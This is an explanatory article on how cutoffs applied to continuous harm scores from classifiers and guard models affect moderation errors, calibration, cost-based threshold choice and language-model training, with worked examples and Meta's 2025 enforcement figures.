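# How Binary Harm Thresholds on Continuous Scores Shape Training and Evaluation

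## What a harm score measures and what a cutoff does

A harm score is a number assigned to a text, higher when the text is more harmful or more likely to be harmful. People sometimes assign it by hand, but it usually comes from a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories), a guard model (a language model trained to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe) or a judge (a model that grades another model's output). Most users of these scores need a yes or no, so they pick a cutoff, also called a threshold, and treat every text that scores at or above it as unacceptable. Replacing the graded score with that yes or no is called binarization.

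Suppose a chatbot drafts three answers and a classifier scores them for harm at 0.49, 0.51 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the user sees only the first answer, even though the second scores almost the same as the first and far below the third. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, gives a similar example of a spam filter that scores two emails 0.51 and 0.99. Both go to the spam folder at a cutoff of 0.5, but only the second does at 0.95.

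The arithmetic inside a guard model makes the mismatch plainer. Before the model answers "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a raw number for each word. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, turn the two raw numbers into a probability with a standard formula:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The score depends only on the gap between the two raw numbers. A gap of −0.04 gives a score of 0.49, a gap of +0.04 gives 0.51, and a gap of about 4.60 gives 0.99. The answers scored 0.49 and 0.51 fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, but their gaps differ by only 0.08. The answers scored 0.51 and 0.99 fall on the same side, and their gaps differ by about 4.56, some 57 times as much.

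### Three meanings of a score

A score of 0.6 can be a statement about a label, about readers or about harm, and it matters which.

OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for categories such as harassment or violence. The score represents the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category. On this reading, a score of 0.6 means the classifier estimates a 60% chance that someone applying the written policy would label the text harmful. Even this reading may be too strong, because an older version of OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned against interpreting the scores as probabilities.

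A score can also stand for the share of people who find a text harmful. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes its score as "the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic". A score of 0.6 might then involve no uncertainty. It could mean that six in ten readers find the text toxic and four don't, without anyone having to decide which group is right.

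These two readings are easy to confuse, but they can give different numbers when several opinions are combined into one label. Suppose each reader has a 0.6 chance of finding a text harmful, and five readers vote independently. If the majority decides, the text is labeled "harmful" with probability 0.68. If one objection is enough, the probability is 0.99. The correct score for the same text can therefore be 0.60, 0.68 or 0.99, depending on what the score is meant to predict. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) considered both the highest rating and the median as ways to combine five graded ratings per comment. A single outlier can raise the highest rating without changing the median.

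Severity, meaning how bad the harm would be, is a separate quantity. Microsoft grades content as safe, low, medium or high, and its example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." Almost every reader would call that an insult, so a classifier that predicts whether people will label a text insulting should score it close to 1 even though the insult is mild. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," which describes something arguably worse.

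Some tools report both the probability and the severity of harm. A sample output in *Safety and content filters*, Google's guide for its cloud customers, shows a response with a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. Google's services differ in which scores they apply the cutoff to. The filter in the Gemini developer service blocks on probability alone, whereas the cloud service's API uses probability and severity together by default. The meaning of "severity" can also vary. In AWS's *Score definitions*, a severity score measures how strongly a text matches a harm category, which is closer to how clearly the text is an insult than to how much damage it would do.

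Some researchers have tried to measure severity directly. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) proposes a continuous scale that runs from supportive speech about a group, through neutral speech, to hate speech and finally calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use that scale with a formula that separates the comment from the person rating it. For a question with only two possible answers, it reduces to:

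log-odds of "yes" = θ − δ − α

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to say yes to the question (it is harder to agree that a comment calls for genocide than that it is disrespectful), and α is how strict the rater is. If θ − δ = 1, a rater with α = 0 says yes 73% of the time and a rater with α = 2 says yes 27% of the time, even though the comment is equally hateful in both cases. The yes rate therefore depends on both the comment's severity and the rater's strictness, and a classifier trained only on these yes-or-no answers has no direct evidence about severity.

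### The cutoff rule and its errors

The rule flags a text if its score s is at or above the cutoff t and passes it otherwise. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) emphasize in *Threshold Choice Methods* that a model that produces scores becomes a classifier in the strict sense only when somebody chooses t. The same model with two different cutoffs is two different classifiers. Ding and colleagues score texts from 0 to 100 and suggest cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. A text that scores 45 is unsafe under the first two settings and safe under the third.

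A cutoff doesn't have to be at the midpoint of the scale. In the OpenAI forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported an image flagged for violence with a score of about 0.35. The effect of a fixed cutoff can also change over time. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers who set their own cutoffs may have to recalibrate them.

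Comparing the rule's output with the truth gives four outcomes. "Truth" here means the verdict of a trusted process, such as a careful panel applying a written policy. A text that the rule flags is a true positive if it is harmful and a false positive if it is acceptable. A text that the rule doesn't flag is a false negative if it is harmful and a true negative if it is acceptable. The ten chatbot answers below are invented. Each has a score, which stands for the probability of a harmful label, and a severity from 0 to 4.

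| Answer | Harm score | Panel's verdict | Severity | Outcome at cutoff 0.5 | Outcome at cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0.04 | acceptable | 0 | true negative | true negative |
| History of a siege | 0.11 | acceptable | 0 | true negative | true negative |
| Polite advice to stop taking insulin | 0.22 | harmful | 4 | false negative | false negative |
| Plot of a murder mystery | 0.36 | acceptable | 0 | true negative | true negative |
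| Rude joke about a senator | 0.49 | acceptable | 0 | true negative | true negative |
| Rude joke about a goalkeeper | 0.51 | acceptable | 0 | false positive | true negative |
| Dictionary entry for a slur | 0.68 | acceptable | 0 | false positive | true negative |
| Threat of a beating | 0.77 | harmful | 3 | true positive | false negative |
| Tips for stalking a former partner | 0.90 | harmful | 3 | true positive | true positive |
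| "You are an idiot" | 0.99 | harmful | 1 | true positive | true positive |

The usual measures come from counting true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Formula | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of flagged texts that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Recall: share of harmful texts that the rule flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
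| False positive rate: share of acceptable texts that the rule flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0/6 = 0.00 |
| Share of all texts that the rule flags | (TP + FP) / all | 5/10 = 0.50 | 2/10 = 0.20 |

Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 removes the flags from the goalkeeper joke and the dictionary entry, which are harmless, but also from the threat. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is. A higher cutoff can never increase recall or the false positive rate, because it can only reduce the set of flagged texts. Precision usually rises, but it can fall. If the panel had found "You are an idiot" acceptable, precision would be 0.5 at a cutoff of 0.8 and zero at 0.95, where that is the only text still flagged.

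None of these measures uses the severity column. Recall counts the insult and the insulin advice as one harmful text each, even though the advice could kill someone. The advice scores below both cutoffs because it is calmly worded. The severity points for the ten answers add up to 11, although this is a crude total because a 4 need not be four times as bad as a 1. The answers flagged by the lower cutoff account for 7 of those points, and those flagged by the higher one account for 4, or 36%, although its recall is 50%.

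### Looking at every cutoff at once

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. With a cutoff above 0.99, the rule flags nothing and both rates are zero. Lowering the cutoff past 0.99, 0.90 and 0.77 flags three harmful answers, which raises recall to 0.75 while the false positive rate stays at zero. The next four answers are acceptable, so flagging them raises the false positive rate to 0.67 with no gain in recall. The cutoff reaches the insulin advice only after passing those four. In a sample this small, the two rates rise at different steps, although course notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, explain that lowering the threshold raises both together.

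The area under the ROC curve summarizes the curve in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the harmful text scores higher in 20 of them, so the area is 0.83. The curve and its area depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would change neither. But squaring would lower the goalkeeper joke's score from 0.51 to 0.26, and a cutoff of 0.5 would no longer flag it.

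A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the texts it scores around 0.7 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. The five lower answers in the table have an average score of 0.24, and one in five is harmful, which is close. The five upper answers average 0.77 and three in five are harmful, so those scores look too high, although ten texts are too few to judge calibration. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* that abuse scores usually rank texts without measuring how far apart they are. A score twice as high need not mean that abuse is twice as likely or twice as strong. Calibration can make scores match the likelihood of abuse, but it doesn't make them measure strength, because a perfectly calibrated classifier should still give a mild but unmistakable insult a score near 1.

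The exceedance curve needs no verdicts at all. For each possible cutoff it gives the share of outputs that score at or above it. For the ten answers it stands at 0.5 when the cutoff is 0.5, at 0.2 when the cutoff is 0.8, and at 0.1 when the cutoff is 0.95. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the share that a rule flags at a given threshold the predicted positive rate, and it ties the other measures together:

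share flagged = (share harmful × recall) + (share acceptable × false positive rate)

At the lower cutoff this comes to 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.5, as expected. A single flag rate is only one point on the exceedance curve, so it doesn't show how the scores are spread on either side of the cutoff. If the top five answers had all scored 0.55, the share above 0.5 would still be one half, but the share above 0.8 would be zero.

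### What binarization discards and adds

The ten answers all have different scores, so the scores show which answer in each of the 45 pairs is more likely to be harmful. A cutoff at 0.5 keeps the order of only the 25 pairs with one answer on each side, and a cutoff at 0.8 keeps only 16. A cutoff also removes the distances between scores. At 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", and scores of 0.04 and 0.49 both become "no".

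Binarization exaggerates small differences between scores on opposite sides of the cutoff and hides larger differences between scores on the same side. With a cutoff of 0.5, raising an answer's score from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its label, but raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 does not. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) describe the same effect in medicine, where researchers split patients into groups such as "hypertensive" and "not hypertensive". Patients just either side of the cutoff are then treated as very different, even though they are very similar. The paper also reports that splitting a measurement at its median reduces a study's statistical power as much as discarding a third of its data.

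Their complaint is about analysis, where scores don't have to be split. Decisions do require a cutoff, because an answer either reaches the user or it doesn't, and a moderator has to remove a post or leave it up. But people can still keep the score afterwards. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists flags and scores side by side in the model's output, so a developer can act on the flag and store the score.

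### Where cutoffs enter the training of a language model

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, compare its predictions with the token that actually comes next, and adjust its internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text. In the next stage, called supervised fine-tuning, developers apply much the same procedure to a far smaller set of example conversations that show how an assistant should respond, including when it should decline.

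The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by rewards. The model writes its own answers to a prompt, and a judge, a person or an automatic check gives each one a numerical reward. An update then makes highly rewarded answers more probable and poorly rewarded ones less probable. This method requires a way to grade answers, but nobody has to write an ideal one. Guard models can be trained in the same sequence. Ding and colleagues first train theirs on scored texts with written reasons, then reward it more the closer its score comes to a target.

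A cutoff can enter this process before any training starts. Developers may score the pages they have collected and delete those at or above some level. With a cutoff of 0.5, a page at 0.51 contributes nothing, while a page at 0.49 counts as much as a clearly harmless one. The classifier that scores the pages has often learned from yes-or-no labels, so its scores already reflect an earlier cutoff, applied when someone turned raters' opinions into labels. In fine-tuning, developers apply the cutoff to requests, and the training examples show refusals for those that count as harmful and full answers for the rest. In reinforcement learning, developers can use the judge's score as it stands, or convert it into pass or fail and reward only the passes. They can also limit the average harm score across many answers, which differs from a cutoff on each answer because many harmless answers can offset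 a harmful one.

Cutoffs are also used after training. A guard model may block individual answers before users see them. Evaluators who try to provoke harmful output report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, so they must decide how harmful an answer has to be to count as a success. The cutoffs can differ across stages. A company could filter pages at 0.8, reward answers that score below 0.5, and test the finished model with a different judge whose "yes" corresponds to neither number.

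## Choosing a cutoff: error costs, base rates and calibration

Raising the cutoff blocks fewer acceptable texts but lets more harmful ones through. If the scores are calibrated probabilities and someone can say how bad each kind of error is, a short calculation gives the best cutoff.

### The cost rule

Call the cost of a false positive C_FP, the cost of a false negative C_FN, and the probability that a text is harmful p. Flagging the text is a mistake only if it is acceptable, so flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Passing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so passing costs p × C_FN on average. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

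p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan, whose *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* appeared in 2001.

Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9. The cutoff is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For a text with a 30% chance of being harmful, the average loss is 0.7 if it is flagged and 2.7 if it is passed, so the rule flags it. For a text with a 5% chance, the average loss is 0.95 if it is flagged and 0.45 if it is passed, so the rule lets it through. At exactly 10%, the average loss is 0.9 either way.

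The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) works through the opposite case, where a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative and the cutoff rises to 0.8. Any cutoff on a calibrated score therefore implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose that ratio. A cutoff of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, while 0.95 implies that blocking an acceptable text is 19 times as bad as passing a harmful one.

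The ten chatbot answers in the previous section show how much the weight given to each kind of error matters. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff of 0.5 has a weighted error total of 11, from two false alarms and one miss. The cutoff of 0.8 has two misses, for a total of 18. The cutoff of 0.1 flags everything except the bread recipe, including the advice to stop taking insulin. It has five false alarms and no misses, so its total of 5 is the lowest of the three.

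With a single value for C_FN, missing the insulin advice still counts as no worse than missing a mild insult. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows a separate cutoff for each item when costs differ between items, so the rule can account for severity. If missing an insult is half as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for insults is 0.67. If missing lethal medical advice is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for that advice is 0.01. The system then needs an estimate of severity as well as a probability.

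The formula doesn't specify the error costs, which fall on different people. A false positive affects the writer of the blocked post, while a false negative affects whoever the harmful text hurts. Two people who agree about every probability can still want very different cutoffs because they weigh these errors differently.

### When harm is rare

If 1,000 of a million texts (0.1%) are harmful, a classifier with 90% recall correctly flags 900 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable texts. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 8%, even though its recall and false positive rate sound good. If 10% of the texts were harmful, the same rates would give 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, a precision of 91%.

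If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as 9, using this classifier is worse than flagging nothing. Flagging nothing means 1,000 misses, for a total of 9,000. Using the classifier means 9,990 false alarms and 100 misses, for a total of 10,890. The classifier is better than flagging nothing only if a miss counts more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm. If the scores were calibrated for these million texts and the cutoff were 0.1, at least 10% of the flagged texts would be harmful. Only about 8% are, so either the cutoff is too low or the scores are too high.

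Scores can be too high because developers often train guard models on data where harmful texts are common. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on 40,000 examples, half of them unsafe, and its default rule assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally likely. Suppose a guard's scores are calibrated for such a mixture and a developer uses it where 0.1% of texts are harmful. Harmful texts are then 999 times rarer relative to acceptable ones, so the odds of harm, p / (1 − p), shrink by a factor of 999. To flag texts whose probability of harm in use is at least 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, the developer would need a cutoff at odds of 999/9 = 111 on the guard's own scale, which is a score of 0.991.

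Rarity can also change which model is best. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested several language models as moderators on seven sets of texts, each about half harmful, and compared them with this formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of texts that are harmful, and λ is how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The table shows the formula's results for three of Hu's models, all small by current standards, with an added row for flagging nothing.

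| Moderator | False positive rate | Miss rate | Cost: 50% harmful, λ = 1 | Cost: 5% harmful, λ = 1 | Cost: 50% harmful, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 2.75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 5.00 |

Each of the three models has the lowest weighted error in one column. OLMo misses more than half of the harmful texts, but it does best when harm is rare because it raises the fewest false alarms. But flagging nothing has a lower weighted error than any of the models when 5% of texts are harmful and the two kinds of error count equally. These error rates come from each model's default yes-or-no answer, and a higher cutoff could do better.

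### F1 and false positive budgets

Many researchers choose a cutoff without putting a price on errors. They try every cutoff and keep the one with the highest F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) contrasts this search with the cost rule, which gives the cutoff directly once the costs are known. The two methods can give different cutoffs. For the ten answers, a cutoff of about 0.7 gives the highest F1, 0.86, but it misses the insulin advice while avoiding every false alarm. If a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a miss has a cost of 9, the total cost is 9 at that cutoff and 5 at the cost rule's cutoff of 0.1.

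Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when scores are calibrated, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. F1 cannot exceed 1, so this cutoff never exceeds 0.5, however serious false alarms are. The ten answers break this limit because they are too few for the verdicts to match the scores. The cutoff also depends on the other texts in the batch. In an example from the paper, a text with a 10% chance of belonging to the category is flagged if every other text in the batch has a lower chance. If the others all have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, the cutoff is about 1/3, and the same text is not flagged.

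Lipton and colleagues also consider a classifier that has learned nothing and gives every text the same score. Maximizing F1 then means flagging everything, no matter how rare the category is. On the million texts above, that would produce 999,000 false alarms and an F1 of 0.002. F1 does not count true negatives, which here are the acceptable texts that a classifier leaves unflagged.

An operator can instead limit the false positive rate, for example to 1% of acceptable texts, and pick the lowest cutoff that stays within that limit. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score gives higher recall at the same false positive rate than the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the text if it were harmful divided by its probability if it were safe. Lek and colleagues built their guard to estimate it.

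A budget is practical because developers can estimate the false positive rate from acceptable texts alone, which are plentiful, and the number of false alarms stays predictable. With a 1% budget, a million texts produce 9,990 false alarms if 0.1% are harmful and 9,500 if 5% are. But the budget is the same whether the harmful texts are insults or instructions for a weapon, so it can allow far too few or far too many false alarms for the harm involved.

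An operator might also fix the share of texts to flag, for example because staff can read only so many a day. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared two models under different ways of setting the cutoff, averaging the losses over a range of error costs. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the average loss was 0.510 for model A and 0.375 for model B. Setting the cutoff from the costs reduced the losses to 0.328 for A and 0.231 for B. When the costs instead determined what share of cases to flag, A had the lower loss, 0.188 compared with 0.248 for B. Model A ranked the cases better, but its scores were worse as probabilities, and a rule that fixes the share flagged uses only the ranking.

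### When scores are not probabilities

The cost rule treats a score of 0.1 as a 10% chance of harm. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost-based cutoffs become unreliable when scores are poorly calibrated or overconfident (too close to 0 or 1). All six general-purpose language models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident.

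Hu corrected the scores with temperature scaling. This method takes the gap between the model's two raw numbers, the same kind of gap that produces a guard model's score, and divides it by a constant called the temperature. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, the best fit for Llama-3.1-8B, a score of 0.99 falls to 0.62 and a score of 0.1 rises to 0.44. A developer who applied a cutoff of 0.1 to that model's uncorrected scores would pass texts with up to a 44% chance of being harmful. That limit would be right if a miss were about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, but the developer chose 0.1 because they considered a miss nine times as bad.

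Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature, so it doesn't change decisions made at the default cutoff of 0.5. Hu found that it reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the false positive and miss rates unchanged. It benefits people who use a different cutoff. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good moderation. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo had the lowest calibration error and the highest miss rate.

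*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that calibrating the scores and then applying the cutoff set by the error costs gives the best decisions available from those scores. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that when the costs or the share of harmful texts change, calibrated scores need only a new calculation, while uncalibrated scores require a search for a new cutoff.

The calculated cutoff can come close to the best one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models on a task unrelated to moderation, in which a wrong automatic action cost ten times as much as asking a person to check. For one well-calibrated model, the calculated cutoff cost 0.248 per item, compared with 0.234 for the cutoff found by searching for the lowest cost on the calibration data. When errors cost a hundred times as much as a check, the searched cutoff did worse for another model, costing 0.90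 per item compared with 0.59 for the calculated one. Very few errors occur near such an extreme cutoff, which left little data for the search and also makes calibration hard to verify there.

Calibration cannot separate texts that have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) studied a guard that writes out its reasoning, about 238 tokens on average, before giving a verdict on a text or image. 99.8% of the guard's scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false positive rate was capped at 1%.

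Suppose a guard gives a score of 1, the maximum, to 80% of harmful texts and 10% of acceptable ones. Flagging every text with that score produces ten times as many false positives as a 1% limit allows, and the cutoff can't be raised any further. The operator could meet the limit by flagging a random tenth of those texts, but recall would fall from 80% to 8%. A guard with the same yes-or-no accuracy but graded scores might have ranked most of the harmful texts above the acceptable ones.

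The scores are probably extreme because the guard's written reasoning usually settles the verdict before the guard states it. Scoring each text by how often the guard answers "harmful" over several runs would still leave most texts at 0 or 1, because only 2.5% of verdicts on text changed when Na reran the reasoning. Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing reasoning. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced that to 1.5%. Na tested only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks, so other reasoning guards may behave differently.

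Graded scores still need a suitable cutoff. Na also used ResponseGuard to check answers after each sentence and stop them at a score of 0.5. This stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Repeated checks give a harmless answer many chances to reach the cutoff. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 20-sentence answer would have an 18% chance of being stopped.

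### One cutoff, different error rates

A single cutoff can give groups of people very different error rates, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated for every group. In this invented example, each group writes 1,000 posts, every post scores either 0.1 or 0.6, and the cutoff is 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts scored 0.1 | 900 | 600 |
| Posts scored 0.6 | 100 | 400 |
| False positives among acceptable posts | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 160 of 700 (22.9%) |
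| Misses among harmful posts | 90 of 150 (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an acceptable post from group B is almost five times as likely to be flagged. Group B has more posts in the range where the classifier is unsure. A higher cutoff for group B alone would prevent its false positives, but it would also let through all 300 of its harmful posts. The platform would also have to guess each writer's group and treat two posts with the same probability of harm differently. A classifier that better distinguished harmful posts from acceptable ones would help without these problems.

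Scores may also be wrong for one group in particular. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that in several widely used collections of tweets, features of African American English were correlated with labels such as "offensive". Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets by self-identified African Americans offensive as tweets by others. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect, so part of the problem lay in the labels. Checking calibration can't reveal that kind of error, because it compares the scores with the same labels.

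Mentions of identity can raise scores too. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan et al., 2019) proposes ways to detect this without choosing a cutoff. One measure is the chance that a toxic comment that doesn't mention a given identity scores higher than a harmless comment that does. If that chance is low, any cutoff that catches most toxic comments will also flag many harmless comments that mention the identity.

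Newer models still make mistakes of this type. In one of Hu's examples, two of the models flagged a writer's description of coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo, which rarely flags harmless statements, did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Hu gives no error rates by dialect or group, so these examples show that the problem persists but not how common it is. They also come from a set that leaves out statements rated 3 on a five-point toxicity scale, which are closest to the cutoff.

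### Meta raises its removal thresholds

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, raised its cutoffs in 2025 and has published figures from before and after. In a video that January, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before they took content down. He called this a tradeoff in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but make fewer wrongful removals. Under the cost rule, Meta was treating false positives as worse, relative to misses, than it had before. Raising a cutoff from 0.8 to 0.95, for example, would mean treating a false positive as 19 times as bad as a miss, up from 4 times. Meta's reports don't give the actual thresholds.

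Meta estimated in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. It was then removing millions of pieces of content a day. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

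Meta first published worldwide precision figures in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. According to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the mistake rate stayed steady in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

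Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking material. Between the end of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more, over a longer period.

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
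|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewer training and workflows |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
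| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Each increase is small as a share of all views, but the last figure is about three times the first. Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is the best evidence that the new approach let more harmful content through, because it had little reason to blame its own changes if they weren't responsible. The later figures are harder to interpret. The changes to reviewer training affected how people labeled the samples Meta uses to measure prevalence, so part of the apparent rise may come from stricter labeling. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in its 2026 figures.

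Meta made several other changes besides raising the thresholds. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave others more information, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It stopped scanning for less severe violations and relied more on users to report them. Any of these steps could have reduced mistakes without a change of cutoff. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender in January 2025, and in March 2026 it announced a new definition of "violence inducing entities". A post can stop counting as a violation when a rule changes, even if its score stays the same.

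The drop in mistakes may partly reflect a drop in removals. eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. If a company halves its removals and 15% of them are wrong both before and after, its mistakes also fall by half, but its precision stays at 85%. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so the rise to about 91% on Facebook could be anywhere from one to eleven percentage points.

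Precision also leaves out violations that Meta failed to remove. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a sample of the content Meta acted on and estimate what share broke the rules. A company could achieve very high precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, describes a report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. That finding and Meta's 91% could both be correct, because precision doesn't count hateful comments that stay up.

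## What a score learns from yes-or-no labels

The yes-or-no labels that most harm classifiers learn from already contain a cutoff, which restricts what a developer can do with the scores later.

### Ten annotators and one label

Suppose ten annotators read a comment and four call it toxic. If the training label is "toxic" only when at least half of the annotators call a comment toxic, this one is labeled "not toxic", the same as a comment that nobody called toxic. With one more toxic vote, it would have had the same label as a comment that all ten called toxic.

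Ties count as toxic in the usual treatment of Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million comments from news sites that Google's Jigsaw unit released. Borkan and colleagues explain that annotators chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". The published data combine the first two answers into the share of annotators who considered each comment toxic. Jigsaw then sponsored a competition to predict that share. According to notebook.community's *P3 ConversationsToxicityDetection*, the evaluation counted a comment as toxic if its share was at least 0.5.

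Later users of the data often kept only the yes-or-no label. Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, a downloadable version of the dataset, uses the 0.5 rule and marks about 8% of comments as toxic. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) also converts the shares for 448,000 comments into majority verdicts.

A developer can train on the share instead. Classifiers usually learn by reducing a loss, which for a label y and a score q is

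loss = −y × log(q) − (1 − y) × log(1 − q)

For the comment that four of ten annotators called toxic, y is 0 with the majority label and 0.4 with the share of toxic votes. The loss is lowest when the score equals y. A score of 0.01 has a loss of 0.01 against the majority label and 1.85 against the share.

A model is trained on many similar comments, and some of them are labeled "toxic" because of who happened to rate them. The table shows what a perfect model would learn if ten annotators voted independently and a comment needed at least five votes to be labeled "toxic".

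| Chance that an annotator calls the comment toxic | Score learned from shares | Score learned from yes-or-no labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |

The score in the last column climbs steeply near the threshold and then flattens. Comments that 80% and 90% of people find toxic differ by only about 0.006 in this score, compared with 0.1 in the other. The score still ranks comments correctly, so in theory someone could recover the share from it, but a real model's errors would usually hide a difference that small.

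### How much the votes are worth

In some datasets, annotators rarely agree completely. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied Instagram comments that five annotators graded for cyberbullying. Among the 9,553 comments that counted as cyberbullying and had a single most common severity grade, all five annotators chose the same grade for only 4.1%. For another 20.4%, the most common grade received at most two of the five votes.

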